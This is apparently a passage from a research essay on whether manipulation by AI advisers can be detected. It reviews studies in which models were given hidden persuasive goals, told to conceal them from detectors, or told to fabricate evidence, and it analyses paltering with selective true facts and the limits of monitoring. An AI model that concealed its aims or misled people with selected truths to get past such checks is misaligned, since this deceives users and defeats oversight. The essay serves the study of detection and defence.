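Other lists are based on how people manipulate each other. For *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) labelled 4,000 dialogues from film scripts with the techniques that characters used and the vulnerabilities they targeted. According to Dartmouth's *Can Large Language Models Identify Manipulative Language?*, the researchers found the dialogues partly by searching for 175 phrases that manipulators often use, such as "You are too sensitive". The language models they tested, including GPT-4, did poorly at detecting manipulation and tended to mistake rude language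 for it.

Film dialogue is a questionable stand-in for ordinary conversation. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) criticises film dialogue for relying on familiar tropes and uses reality television instead, while *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) draws 5,000 dialogues from web videos. These sources are closer to everyday speech, but they still show people manipulating other people, and an AI adviser has no reason to use some human tactics, such as losing its temper or threatening someone's career.

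*The Hidden Puppet Master* lists 17 tactics a chatbot might use to manipulate people. They include emotional pressure (such as guilt and flattery), appeals to what other people do or think, and ways of directing attention (such as presenting one option as the default). Honest advisers also use some of these tactics. A doctor cites medical authorities, and a friend may describe how much better life could be after a change of job. When two trained annotators labelled 98 messages, they chose the same tactic only 55 per cent of the time. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.47.

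### Do more cues mean more influence?

Two studies from March 2026 compared manipulative cues with their effects on real people. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, two investment funds or two health supplements, and rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the subject.

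About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden objective to move them toward one side. In the "explicit steering" version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues. In the "non-explicit" version, they gave it only the objective and told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or donating part of their payment to a campaign group the researchers had invented.

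A language model then checked every reply in the public policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an outside group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the participant, casting doubt on the participant's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. The percentages of people in the table come from the study's counts.

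| Public policy experiments | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Neutral or agreeing people who became much more convinced | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Opposed people who changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The explicitly steered model used cues more than three times as often as the other version but had almost the same results, and the differences between the two could be due to chance. Both versions did better than the cards on everything except donations, where the differences could also be due to chance. This doesn't prove that cues are useless, because each version had only about 500 participants who started out opposed. The true share of them who changed their minds could be up to 10 percentage points higher with explicit steering.

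The results for the other subjects were less consistent. For supplements, 55 per cent of opposed participants changed sides after talking to the explicitly steered model, compared with 41 per cent for the other version and 46 per cent for the cards. For investments, explicit steering was better at strengthening existing preferences, by 49 per cent to 42. The researchers counted cues only in the public policy conversations, so it is unclear whether cues produced these gains.

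People were less likely to move in the model's direction in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned an outside group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number they tested. The model may have turned to fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting, in which case those appeals would not be the reason it failed to persuade them.

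### The PUPPET conversations

In the other study, *The Hidden Puppet Master*, 1,035 people in the US and the UK talked to GPT-4o about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. The resulting dataset is called PUPPET. The model had a harmful hidden objective, a benign one or none, and in half of the versions it also used a profile of the participant. When the model had a hidden objective, the software gave it three tactics from the list at each turn, and the model could use one or none.

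Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. For the question about investing, the statement was that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial. Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points, up or down.

The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation using instructions from earlier methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion, including MentalManip. They compared these scores with the size of each participant's belief shift. Eight of the nine scores were practically uncorrelated with it (between -0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of 0.14, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in belief shifts.

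A hidden harmful objective doubled the odds that a participant's belief would move in the harmful direction, but the detectors' scores didn't indicate whose beliefs had moved much.

### Why the cues may have failed to predict the effects

One possible explanation is that the labels were wrong. DeepMind's automatic judge labelled about 95 per cent of clear examples correctly, but only 57 per cent of a harder set, which was mostly replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. On a small sample of the harder replies, experts agreed with the judge only slightly more than expected by chance (an alpha of 0.15), and they did not agree with laypeople at all.

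Unreliable labels weaken a correlation, but they probably don't explain the whole result. If the cue scores in PUPPET were only as reliable as the two annotators' labels, a true correlation of 0.3 would still show up as about 0.2. With 1,035 people, a correlation above about 0.06 would be unlikely to arise by chance. But the automatic scores could be much less reliable than the annotators' labels. In DeepMind's study, the researchers randomly assigned people to the two versions, and comparing their final views doesn't depend on the labels.

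A more serious problem is that PUPPET compared the detectors' scores with the size of a belief shift in either direction. A neutral assistant that taught someone a lot would produce a large shift, and so would a manipulative one that pushed someone away from its hidden objective. A detector could therefore recognise manipulation perfectly and still fail to predict the size of the shift. Movement toward the hidden objective would have been a fairer test.

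Another explanation is that ordinary argument produced most of the effect. Both versions of Gemini could choose good points for their side and answer objections, and a guilt trip may add little to a good argument. In Sabour and colleagues' study, the list of tactics also added almost nothing to the agent's influence. If this explanation is right, an adviser could influence Nora considerably without using any of the listed cues, for example by choosing which true facts to mention.

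The PUPPET transcripts did contain some information about how much participants' beliefs shifted. When the researchers used four language models to predict each participant's final rating, the predicted and actual belief shifts had correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. But the models were also given the participants' initial ratings and messages, so the predictions may have been based on participants expressing agreement rather than on what the AI said.

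Experiments with simulated people give a very different result, but they deserve less weight than the human studies. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models advise a "user" played by GPT-4o in 13,000 short conversations, and scored each conversation for 15 manipulation strategies. Higher manipulation scores went with lower resistance from the user, with a correlation of -0.89. The correlation is so strong partly because each data point is an average over 200 conversations, which removes most of the differences between individuals. GPT-4o also judged the conversations, so the same assumptions about what successful manipulation looks like may have shaped both the user's replies and the judgements.

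### What training can find in the wording

A judge can miss manipulation because the message contains no sign of it, or because the judge doesn't know which signs to look for. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that helps distinguish these causes. They had 15 models act as company chat assistants and advise customers choosing between two options. They first asked each model 20 times, without any instruction, which option it would recommend, then told it to promote the other one.

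In one case, an airline customer who said that money was extremely tight was choosing between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it wrote that "considering how tight things are right now" the customer should take the voucher. The researchers call this an exploitative push, because the assistant turned something the customer disclosed into a reason or pressure to take the company's option.

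Researchers generated 619,600 replies and trained detectors on labelled examples. The test sets contained equal numbers of exploitative pushes and other sales talk. The best detector told them apart with 79 per cent accuracy when given only the reply, and 83 per cent when also given the customer's message. Language models without this training averaged at most 62 per cent. The trained detectors lost little accuracy when the researchers paraphrased the replies and banned giveaway phrases such as "given your", so they did not depend only on stock phrases.

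The detector had more trouble with sympathetic language. An assistant may mention a customer's anxiety to comfort her or to hurry her into a decision, and it can use mostly the same words for both. The detector missed up to 30 per cent of attempts to exploit vulnerable customers.

The researchers also trained detectors to tell whether a model was pushing an option on a company's instruction or on its own. A detector's score was how often it ranked an instructed push above an uninstructed one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The detectors scored about 95 per cent when the models pursued their goal openly. When the researchers told the models to hide the goal, the score fell to 61 per cent for the kinds of model the detectors had been trained on and 53 per cent for unfamiliar ones. Two people who judged 50 of the replies in which the goal was hidden did little better than guessing, with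 56 and 66 per cent accuracy.

But the wording still contained traces of the hidden goals. After training that included examples of them, the detectors scored 84 per cent on the unfamiliar models. The earlier detectors had failed because they had not learned what to look for. To train a detector this way for an AI that is hiding a goal of its own, someone would first have to find out which of its messages served that goal.

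### The most that one message can reveal

Detection also has a limit that no amount of training can overcome. Let P be the probability distribution of messages that an honest adviser would send in Nora's situation, and Q the distribution for a manipulative adviser. Nora receives one message, which is equally likely to come from either. Whatever method she uses to judge messages, it defines a set A of messages that she would call manipulative.

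She is right if a manipulative adviser sends a message in A, which has probability Q(A), or if an honest adviser sends a message outside A, which has probability 1 - P(A). Her overall chance of being right is

½ Q(A) + ½ (1 - P(A)) = ½ + ½ (Q(A) - P(A)).

The best she can do is to choose the set that makes Q(A) - P(A) as large as possible. That largest difference is the total variation distance between P and Q, or TV(P,Q). In words, it is the biggest gap between how often the two advisers send messages of any one kind, where a "kind" can be any set of messages at all. It is 0 if they send every message equally often and 1 if they never send the same message. The best possible judge is therefore right with probability

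1/2 + TV(P,Q)/2.

If P and Q are identical, even a judge far more intelligent than the manipulator is right only half the time. Klenk's two advisers, who send Nora the same sentence about pay for different reasons, are an example. A better judge can come closer to the formula's limit but can't exceed it. The formula can also be used to calculate a minimum distance between P and Q from a judge's accuracy. The 83 per cent accuracy that Jiang and colleagues achieved means that exploitative pushes and other sales talk in their tests had a total variation distance of at least 0.66, so the two are far from indistinguishable in present-day models.

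Suppose that a phrase such as "people in your position usually regret waiting" appears in 10 per cent of honest replies and 12 per cent of manipulative ones, and that the replies don't otherwise differ. The total variation distance is 0.02, and the best possible accuracy is 51 per cent. Nora reaches it by calling a reply manipulative whenever it contains the phrase. She correctly classifies 12 per cent of the manipulative replies and 90 per cent of the honest ones, an average of 51 per cent.

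If she thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the adviser was manipulating her, seeing the phrase should raise that only to 1.2 per cent. A longer conversation helps a little. If she receives 20 replies and the phrase occurs independently in each, her best rule is to become suspicious after seeing it three times, and she will be right about 56 per cent of the time. Even that accuracy requires her to know both rates exactly, which no ordinary user would.

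### What many conversations can reveal

An auditor with access to many conversations is in a much better position. Suppose the auditor compares how often Nora's adviser and another adviser known to be honest use the phrase. With about 3,800 replies from each, the auditor would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 10 and 12 per cent, and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if the rates were the same. A company whose adviser talks to thousands of nurses might collect that many replies in a day.

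The auditor would usually not know which phrase to count, and checking 10,000 phrases this way would produce about 500 false alarms by chance. A standard correction raises the number of replies needed from each source to about 14,000, which is still feasible.

Occasional manipulation is much harder to find. If the adviser manipulates in 1 per cent of its conversations and is honest in the rest, its overall use of the phrase rises only from 10 to 10.02 per cent. Detecting that would take about 35 million replies from each source. An auditor who could guess which conversations mattered most to the adviser would need far fewer, because the difference would be larger in those conversations.

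A difference between two advisers does not prove that one is manipulative, because they may have different clients or styles. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each model with itself, with and without the company's instruction. This works when the goal comes from a sentence that researchers can delete. A goal acquired in training would be present in both versions, so the auditor would need to find an honest baseline elsewhere.

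### What it costs to sound honest

The total variation distance between a manipulative adviser's conversations and an honest adviser's also limits the manipulator's influence. Suppose that an honest adviser would lead half of the nurses to choose the clinics. A manipulative adviser can raise the probability of conversations that lead a nurse to choose them by at most this distance. If the distance is 0.02 for whole conversations, the share choosing the clinics can rise to at most 52 per cent. If the two advisers' conversations have exactly the same distribution, the manipulator has no more influence than the honest adviser.

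In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the persuasive chatbot raised the share of people choosing sponsored books from 26.8 to 61.2 per cent, so its conversations must have differed from the neutral chatbot's by at least 0.34. A perfect judge who knew which books were sponsored could therefore tell the two chatbots apart at least 67 per cent of the time. The readers' own reports of bias amount to about 56 per cent accuracy, so they missed some of the evidence in the conversations.

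In experiments, too, models pursued their aims less effectively when told to hide them. The bookshop chatbot became much less persuasive when the researchers told it to conceal its intent. When Jiang and colleagues told openly available models to hide their goals, the share of replies that pushed the company's option fell from 54 to 26 per cent.

This is only partly reassuring. An effect of two extra nurses in every hundred is too small for any nurse to detect reliably in her own case, but it adds up to 200 nurses in 10,000. The bound is also only the maximum influence that a given difference in wording allows, and present-day models seem to fall well short of it. DeepMind's explicitly steered model used many more cues in the policy conversations, which made it easier to detect, without clearly gaining influence. A more capable system could drop the cues that don't work and keep whatever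 does.

Manipulation is also harder to recognise when the judge doesn't know the manipulator's objective. Suppose honest advisers recommend the clinics to half of all nurses and the hospital to the other half, while a manipulative adviser working for the clinics recommends them to everyone. A judge who knows this can be right 75 per cent of the time by calling every recommendation of the clinics manipulative and every recommendation of the hospital honest. If the manipulator is just as likely to be working for the hospital, both recommendations are equally common from honest and manipulative advisers, and the judge can learn nothing from a single recommendation. The manipulator has a large influence on Nora in either case. The judge would need to see a series of recommendations, since an honest adviser would recommend the clinics to 20 nurses in a row only about once in a million times.

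### Evidence beyond the wording

The limit depends on what the judge can observe, so seeing more than the wording can raise it. The most obvious addition is context. "You should take the voucher, since it keeps your options open" is reasonable advice for one customer but exploitative for another. Jiang and colleagues tested how much context matters by reversing what the customer had disclosed, for example changing a statement that money was tight to one that it was not an issue. 4,226 replies counted as exploitative with only one of the two messages. On these, a detector that saw only the reply could do no better than guess, while one that also saw the customer's message was right 96 per cent of the time.

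Nora has more of this context than any auditor. She knows whether she ever told the adviser that she worries about letting people down, and whether it mentioned that worry only when she leaned toward the hospital. But she may be too upset by the remark to examine it calmly, and she doesn't know how the adviser would have treated a nurse who leaned the other way.

She could find out by testing its consistency. In a new conversation, she could describe the same two jobs but say she was already inclined to take the clinics' offer, and see whether the adviser no longer raised doubts. She could also ask it to make the best case for the hospital and compare it with what it had told her before. An adviser pushing one option would have to behave like an honest one across all these conversations, which is harder than doing so in one. The test would work less well if the adviser remembered her or could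 tell she was testing it.

Checkable claims provide another kind of evidence, since one phone call to the hospital could expose a false claim about her ward. Current models may already give users few chances to catch them this way. In the 13,000 conversations that Yue and colleagues examined, the judge found no case in which a model flatly denied a fact or defended a claim after the user had challenged it with evidence, and fabrication was rare. Vagueness and attempts to change how the user saw the situation were more common, and neither is easy to check this way.

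All of these methods require some idea of what an honest adviser would say. For a choice between two jobs, Nora can ask a colleague or another AI system. If her adviser were much more capable than either, even its honest advice might seem strange to them, because they couldn't follow the reasons for it. A difference between its advice and theirs could then come from manipulation or better judgement, and Nora couldn't tell which from the wording alone.

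## Can an AI mislead with true statements alone?

An adviser that never says anything false can still mislead Nora. It can leave out facts that count against the clinics, put the most favourable ones first, or give the pay rise a paragraph and the night shifts half a sentence. Suppose it tells her that the clinics pay 9,000 more, have just bought new scanners and employ two of her former colleagues. All of this is true, but the adviser doesn't mention that both colleagues have handed in their notice.

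Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, distinguish the "local" truth of each claim in an argument from the "global" truth of its conclusion. A fact check tests only local truth, so Nora could check everything the adviser told her and find nothing false.

### What models do with a fixed set of facts

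AI models already slant true facts toward a goal. For *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) wrote 160 scenarios, each with three facts for a decision and three against it. They asked 12 models to briefly summarise the six facts, once neutrally and once in a role with a goal, such as an enrolment specialist whose employer wanted more families to join an insurance plan. They did not tell the models to mislead anyone.

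The models included almost all the unfavourable facts, 99.6 per cent in the neutral summaries and 98.5 per cent in those with a goal. The goal had more effect on order and wording. Favourable facts came before unfavourable ones about 11 percentage points more often, and the wording shifted as much as if the models had rewritten one fact in five from neutral to favourable. In the insurance scenario, a yearly limit of $8,900 on the family's costs became "just $8,900", and a rule that excluded most care outside the plan's network became an "emergency safety net". The same summary also said this rule kept premiums low. That claim was not among the facts, so a fact check would have caught it.

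Two people then compared 50 pairs of summaries with all six facts in front of them. They judged the summary with a goal more misleading 56 per cent of the time in the 25 pairs that the automatic scoring rated most distorted, and 14 per cent of the time in the 25 least distorted pairs. So the scores reflect something readers can see, but the readers often saw nothing wrong even in the worst cases. Nora would also not have the full list of facts to compare.

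The experiment probably understates how much an adviser can mislead by selecting facts, because six facts fit easily into a short summary. Even an honest adviser that knows hundreds of facts about two jobs has to leave most of them out.

### Ten true facts

Choosing which true facts to share can strongly sway a listener who doesn't allow for the selection. Suppose Nora has no initial preference and the adviser gives her ten true facts, all in favour of the clinics. Suppose also that any fact about the jobs has a two-in-three chance of favouring the clinics if they are the better choice, and a one-in-three chance if the hospital is. Each fact in the list is then twice as likely if the clinics are better than if the hospital is.

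If Nora takes the ten facts as a fair sample and they are independent, each one doubles the odds. She ends up at 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of the clinics.

Now suppose she allows a probability s that the adviser would have shown her ten such facts in any case. A list of ten favourable facts can then come about in two ways, by fair sampling or by selection, and its probability is

(1 - s)(2/3)^10 + s if the clinics are better, and

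(1 - s)(1/3)^10 + s if the hospital is better.

Her odds should be the first figure divided by the second. If s is 1 per cent, her odds are about 0.0272 divided by 0.0100, or 2.7 to 1. The table also shows how likely she should think it is, after reading the list, that the adviser selected the facts.

| Suspicion before reading (s) | Odds for the clinics afterwards | Probability of selection afterwards |
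|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 to 1 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 18 to 1 | 10% |
| 1% | 2.7 to 1 | 54% |
| 10% | 1.16 to 1 | 93% |

A small suspicion has such a large effect because a fair sample would rarely be this one-sided. Even if the clinics are better, ten facts chosen at random would all favour them only 1.7 per cent of the time. The list is therefore strong evidence that the adviser picked facts that favour the clinics, but only weak evidence about which job is better.

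If a reader sees a 1 per cent chance that the AI is selecting only favourable facts, a longer list can be less convincing. The odds that the AI's claim is true peak at about 10 to 1 after five favourable facts and fall with each further one, because an unbroken run looks increasingly like selection.

This caution also makes Nora discount honest advice. Suppose the adviser is honest, looked at ten aspects of the jobs at random and found that all ten favoured the clinics. If Nora knew this, she could be almost certain, but if she has a 1 per cent suspicion that the adviser selects its facts, she should be only 73 per cent confident. She has made no mistake, because she can't tell this adviser from one that does select its facts. The more an AI knows, the more useful its honest advice is, and the more she loses by discounting it.

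### Why an adviser might mention drawbacks

An adviser trying to steer someone toward the clinics can be more persuasive by including some facts against them. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a model by Dziuda in which some speakers honestly reveal everything they know and others are strategic. Listeners discount the honest speakers less, so the strategic ones imitate them by reporting some unfavourable evidence.

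The same arithmetic shows how much a selective adviser can gain by mentioning a few drawbacks, and so why a balanced tone is poor evidence of honesty. Suppose the adviser gives Nora eight facts for the clinics and two against. If she believes that only honest advisers mention drawbacks, she moves to 64 to 1, since eight doublings and two halvings leave six doublings. Even if she knows that a selective adviser would always show her this mixture, a 1 per cent suspicion that hers is selective still leaves her at about 16 to 1, compared with 2.7 to 1 for the ten favourable facts. The mixed list gives her much less reason to suspect selection because a fair sample often contains a couple of drawbacks.

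An adviser that knows more facts has more to select from. Suppose the hospital is really the better choice. A colleague who knows 12 facts about the jobs would have at least ten in favour of the clinics in only about one in 1,800 such cases. An adviser that knows 60 facts would have at least ten in more than 99 per cent of them. If Nora judges the adviser by the case a colleague could make, she will greatly underestimate how easily it could make the same case for the wrong job.

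Real facts differ in strength and often depend on one another, and Nora has no exact figure for her suspicion, so she can't use the example to work out what to believe about an actual list. But it shows that she could know every statement on a list is true and still have almost no idea what to conclude from it.

### Persuading a judge who knows the procedure

Knowing what the adviser wants and how it chooses its evidence isn't always enough to protect Nora, as Kamenica and Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both start out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order, and must report the full result honestly.

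Without an investigation, the judge would always acquit, since innocence is more likely. If an investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor wins more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the innocent ones, and clears the other 40. When it points to guilt, the judge knows that the chance of guilt is 50 per cent. She then has no preference between convicting and acquitting, and is assumed to convict. She therefore convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

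The judge has made no error. She knows the prosecutor's aim and the design of the investigation, and she applies the rules of probability correctly. Those rules require only that her beliefs average out to her starting belief of 30 per cent, and they do, because she is 50 per cent confident of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in the other 40. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone, but the prosecutor gets 60 convictions instead of none.

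Nora could be in the same position. Suppose she is 30 per cent confident that the clinics are the better choice and will move if her confidence reaches 50 per cent. An adviser that openly picks which comparison of the two employers to run could get her to move 60 per cent of the time. This would not be manipulation on the hidden-influence account, because the adviser hid nothing about its influence. It could be manipulation on Klenk's account, because the adviser chose the comparison without caring whether it revealed good reasons to her.

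Kamenica and Gentzkow's example depends on the strong assumption that the prosecutor can't conceal or distort the result once it is known. An ordinary chatbot makes no such commitment, so it could run ten comparisons and report only the one that best supports its case. A listener who knew this would trust the chatbot less than the judge trusts the investigation, but one who didn't know would be easier to mislead.

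The judge also knows how often the investigation points to guilt when the defendant is innocent. Nora might be unable to work out the equivalent figure for a comparison designed by a more capable adviser. Tadepalli's *bayesian persuasion*, an essay that applies the model to persuasive AI, adds that defining every possible state of the world would be practically impossible in most real cases. The prosecutor's 60 per cent does show that an AI would still have influence if it were completely open about its aims and methods, but because of these difficulties it is not a forecast of what an AI could achieve.

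### When silence gives the speaker away

An older argument in economics reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagined a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misreport them. If the buyer assumes that anything withheld is bad, the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument at about the same time, and economists call the result unravelling.

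*Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) gives the example of restaurants that receive a hygiene grade from A to F and may choose whether to display it. Restaurants with an A will display it. Customers can then infer that a restaurant with no grade on display has a B or worse, so restaurants with a B will display theirs to avoid being taken for something lower. The same reasoning applies to each lower grade except F, which a restaurant gains nothing by displaying.

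Nora could reason in the same way. If the adviser says nothing about night shifts at the clinics, she can assume they are terrible, because if they were only average, the adviser would have said so to stop her from assuming worse. Selective omission then achieves nothing, and she doesn't need to catch the adviser in a lie or notice anything about its wording.

But this works only under certain conditions. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a single interested party will disclose everything if the listener is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant variables and the party's preferences. So Nora has to know what the adviser knows and which choice it prefers. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

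If the adviser hides its objective, the second condition fails. When Nora doesn't know which job the adviser favours, she can't tell whether its silence about night shifts should count against the clinics or the hospital. Even an adviser no cleverer than Nora could put her in this position by concealing a referral fee.

### Facts that Nora doesn't know to ask about

Greater capability breaks the first condition, that the listener knows what the speaker knows. Nora sometimes won't know whether the adviser has the answer to something she's wondering about. If the clinics might not have published their rota, the adviser could be silent about night shifts because it doesn't know about them. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* notes that unravelling fails in models of this kind, where listeners don't know how much evidence the speaker has and a speaker with no evidence can't prove that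 it has none. Nora can still treat silence as a mildly bad sign.

Nora is worse off if a fact has never occurred to her. Suppose the adviser has worked out from property records and loan filings that the clinics' owner is preparing to sell them. If Nora has never thought of a sale, she won't wonder why the adviser hasn't mentioned one. Halpern and Piermont make this point about customers who have never heard of hygiene grades and so can't conclude anything from a window without one.

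In *Disclosure under Unawareness*, Li and Schipper tested this with an experiment in which a seller could disclose verifiable information about a product with two relevant features. Unravelling was significantly less common when buyers did not know that the second feature existed than when they knew about both. These buyers were unaware of only one feature, while a much more capable adviser might know of many considerations that Nora has never imagined.

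She could ask a general question, such as "Do you know anything that might change my mind?" An adviser restricted to true statements would have to tell her about the sale or avoid answering, and evasion should worry her. This is probably one of the best questions she can ask. But a false "no" would be very hard to expose, because a fact checker would have to know what the adviser knows.

Full disclosure might not help her much either, because she can't read everything a capable system knows. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A sceptical buyer assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the worst one he reported, so she isn't fooled, but she never learns what they are.

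According to Milgrom and Roberts, competition between advisers can reduce the need for this knowledge and sophistication if their interests are sufficiently opposed. An adviser working for the hospital would have a strong reason to tell Nora about the sale. But it would first have to discover the sale itself, which is less likely if the clinics' adviser is much more capable.

People often fail to draw the sceptical inference even in simple cases. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* summarises a laboratory game by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) in which each sender had one piece of information to disclose or withhold. Senders tended to withhold bad results, and receivers were not sceptical enough of senders who disclosed nothing. The unravelling argument therefore describes what an ideal reasoner could do, and most people fall short of that even when the sender is no more capable than they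 are.

### Do large numbers of facts persuade people?

People also seem to respond to the sheer number of facts they are given. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). The researchers told the models to argue for a position using one of eight approaches, and measured participants' agreement with that position on a scale from 0 to 100.

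A model told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by an average of 8.3 points compared with a control group. When told to concentrate on facts and evidence, it shifted them by 10.6 points, more than with any other approach. Some approaches based on psychological theories, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, were less persuasive than the plain instruction. Across the eight approaches, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

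The most persuasive version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when it emphasized facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. In the ten-facts example, a slightly suspicious reader should become less convinced as the one-sided list grows past five facts. The participants evidently didn't react that way on average. This is what one would expect if they treated the facts more like a fair sample than like one side's case, but it doesn't prove that they were naive, because claims differ in strength and a longer case may contain better arguments.

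The more persuasive settings also tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but the most persuasive version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62 per cent of its claims when it concentrated on facts and 78 per cent when it used other approaches. If a model had to make false claims to be fully persuasive, fact-checking would be a good defence.

False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of inaccurate claims was also not associated with persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The errors seem to be a by-product of trying to produce a lot of information. Among the models the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, the larger ones were more persuasive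 and more accurate. A more capable system might therefore make just as many claims with fewer mistakes, leaving fewer errors for a fact checker to find.

### Conspiracy theories with and without false claims

Costello and colleagues tested more directly what happens when a model has to be accurate. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion. An automatic fact check found that 91 per cent of the theories were false.

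The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o. In the table, a claim counts as false if it scored below 40 out of 100 in the fact check.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
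| Told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |

When the model was free to lie, it promoted the theories about as effectively as it argued against them. Participants did not seem to notice which kind of model they had. In the first experiment, they rated the two as about equally unbiased and thought the model promoting the theory made stronger arguments. Instructing the model to be accurate cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds but barely affected the arguments against the theories.

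This is encouraging, but it does not settle the worry about true but selective speech, partly because some of the reduction came from conversations in which the model did not do what the researchers had asked. In about 15 per cent of the conversations, the model told to be accurate did not argue for the theory, and often argued against it. Belief in those conversations fell by an average of 14.4 points. Where the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64 per cent of the standard model's effect, or about 7.6 points. By that reckoning, the conversations in which it did not argue for the theory account for roughly two-fifths of the reduction.

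About one claim in 17 in the remaining conversations was still false. But in the quarter of these conversations with the highest accuracy scores, belief still rose by about 5 points. Costello and colleagues conclude that the model was paltering, for example by emphasising suggestive facts or leaving out context. The instruction to aim for "factual veracity/logical accuracy" as well as persuasion arguably ruled out some misleading uses of true facts, so a model that only had to pass a fact check would have had more freedom to mislead.

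Conspiracy theories are also hard to support with true facts alone. Most are false, and there is plenty of public evidence against them, so a model that has to stay accurate soon runs out of supporting facts. Nora is choosing between two respectable jobs, and there are many true things to say for each, so an accuracy rule would constrain her adviser much less.

A fourth experiment tested four of the most advanced models of the time, which were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 23, 21 and 16 points. About 41 per cent of Claude's claims were false, as were 82 per cent of Grok's and 89 per cent of Gemini's. The models with higher shares of false claims were therefore not more persuasive, although three models are too few to establish a pattern. GPT-5.2 argued against the theories in most conversations despite its instructions, and belief fell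 by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a model that resists such instructions. But a system pursuing its own goals wouldn't need instructions to mislead, and it might keep to an accuracy rule while choosing its facts to suit those goals.

In the first experiment, the researchers undid the damage from the model's lies by having a second AI rebut the false claims after the conversations. Participants ended up believing the theories less than they had at the start. If the first AI had made a selective case using only true claims, the second would have had nothing to rebut. It would have had to supply the missing facts, which would require knowing at least some of what the first AI had left out. Giving the evidence to an AI reader may not be enough. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, found that models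 often accepted rumours based on truthful fragments that did not establish them.

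## Can manipulation be recognised from its outcomes?

An outcome test looks at what people believe and choose after a conversation, not at how the conversation was worded. Suppose a nurses' union found that 70 per cent of the nurses who used Nora's adviser moved to the clinics, compared with 50 per cent of similar nurses who used an honest one. The union would have good evidence of steering without reading any of the messages. With about 90 nurses in each group, it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference this large.

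### Predicting the result without the moves

The case for outcome tests is strongest when the AI is much more capable than the person. *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a weak chess player watching Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster. The spectator can only guess each move by looking for the best one he can find, so he guesses the same way whoever is playing. He can't tell the two players apart by their moves, but he can predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict the turns but can be confident of arriving.

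This idea is associated with the novelist Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that people who write a superhuman chess program cannot predict its exact moves. The stronger they think the program is, the surer they are of the game's result and the less sure they are of its next move.

Something similar may be true of manipulation. Nora may see nothing wrong with any of the adviser's messages, just as the spectator can't see why a move is good. But if the adviser is skilled at getting nurses to choose the clinics, more nurses will choose them, and the adviser can't prevent this without giving up its objective. The increase reflects the combined effect of many small differences in wording that no human reader would notice.

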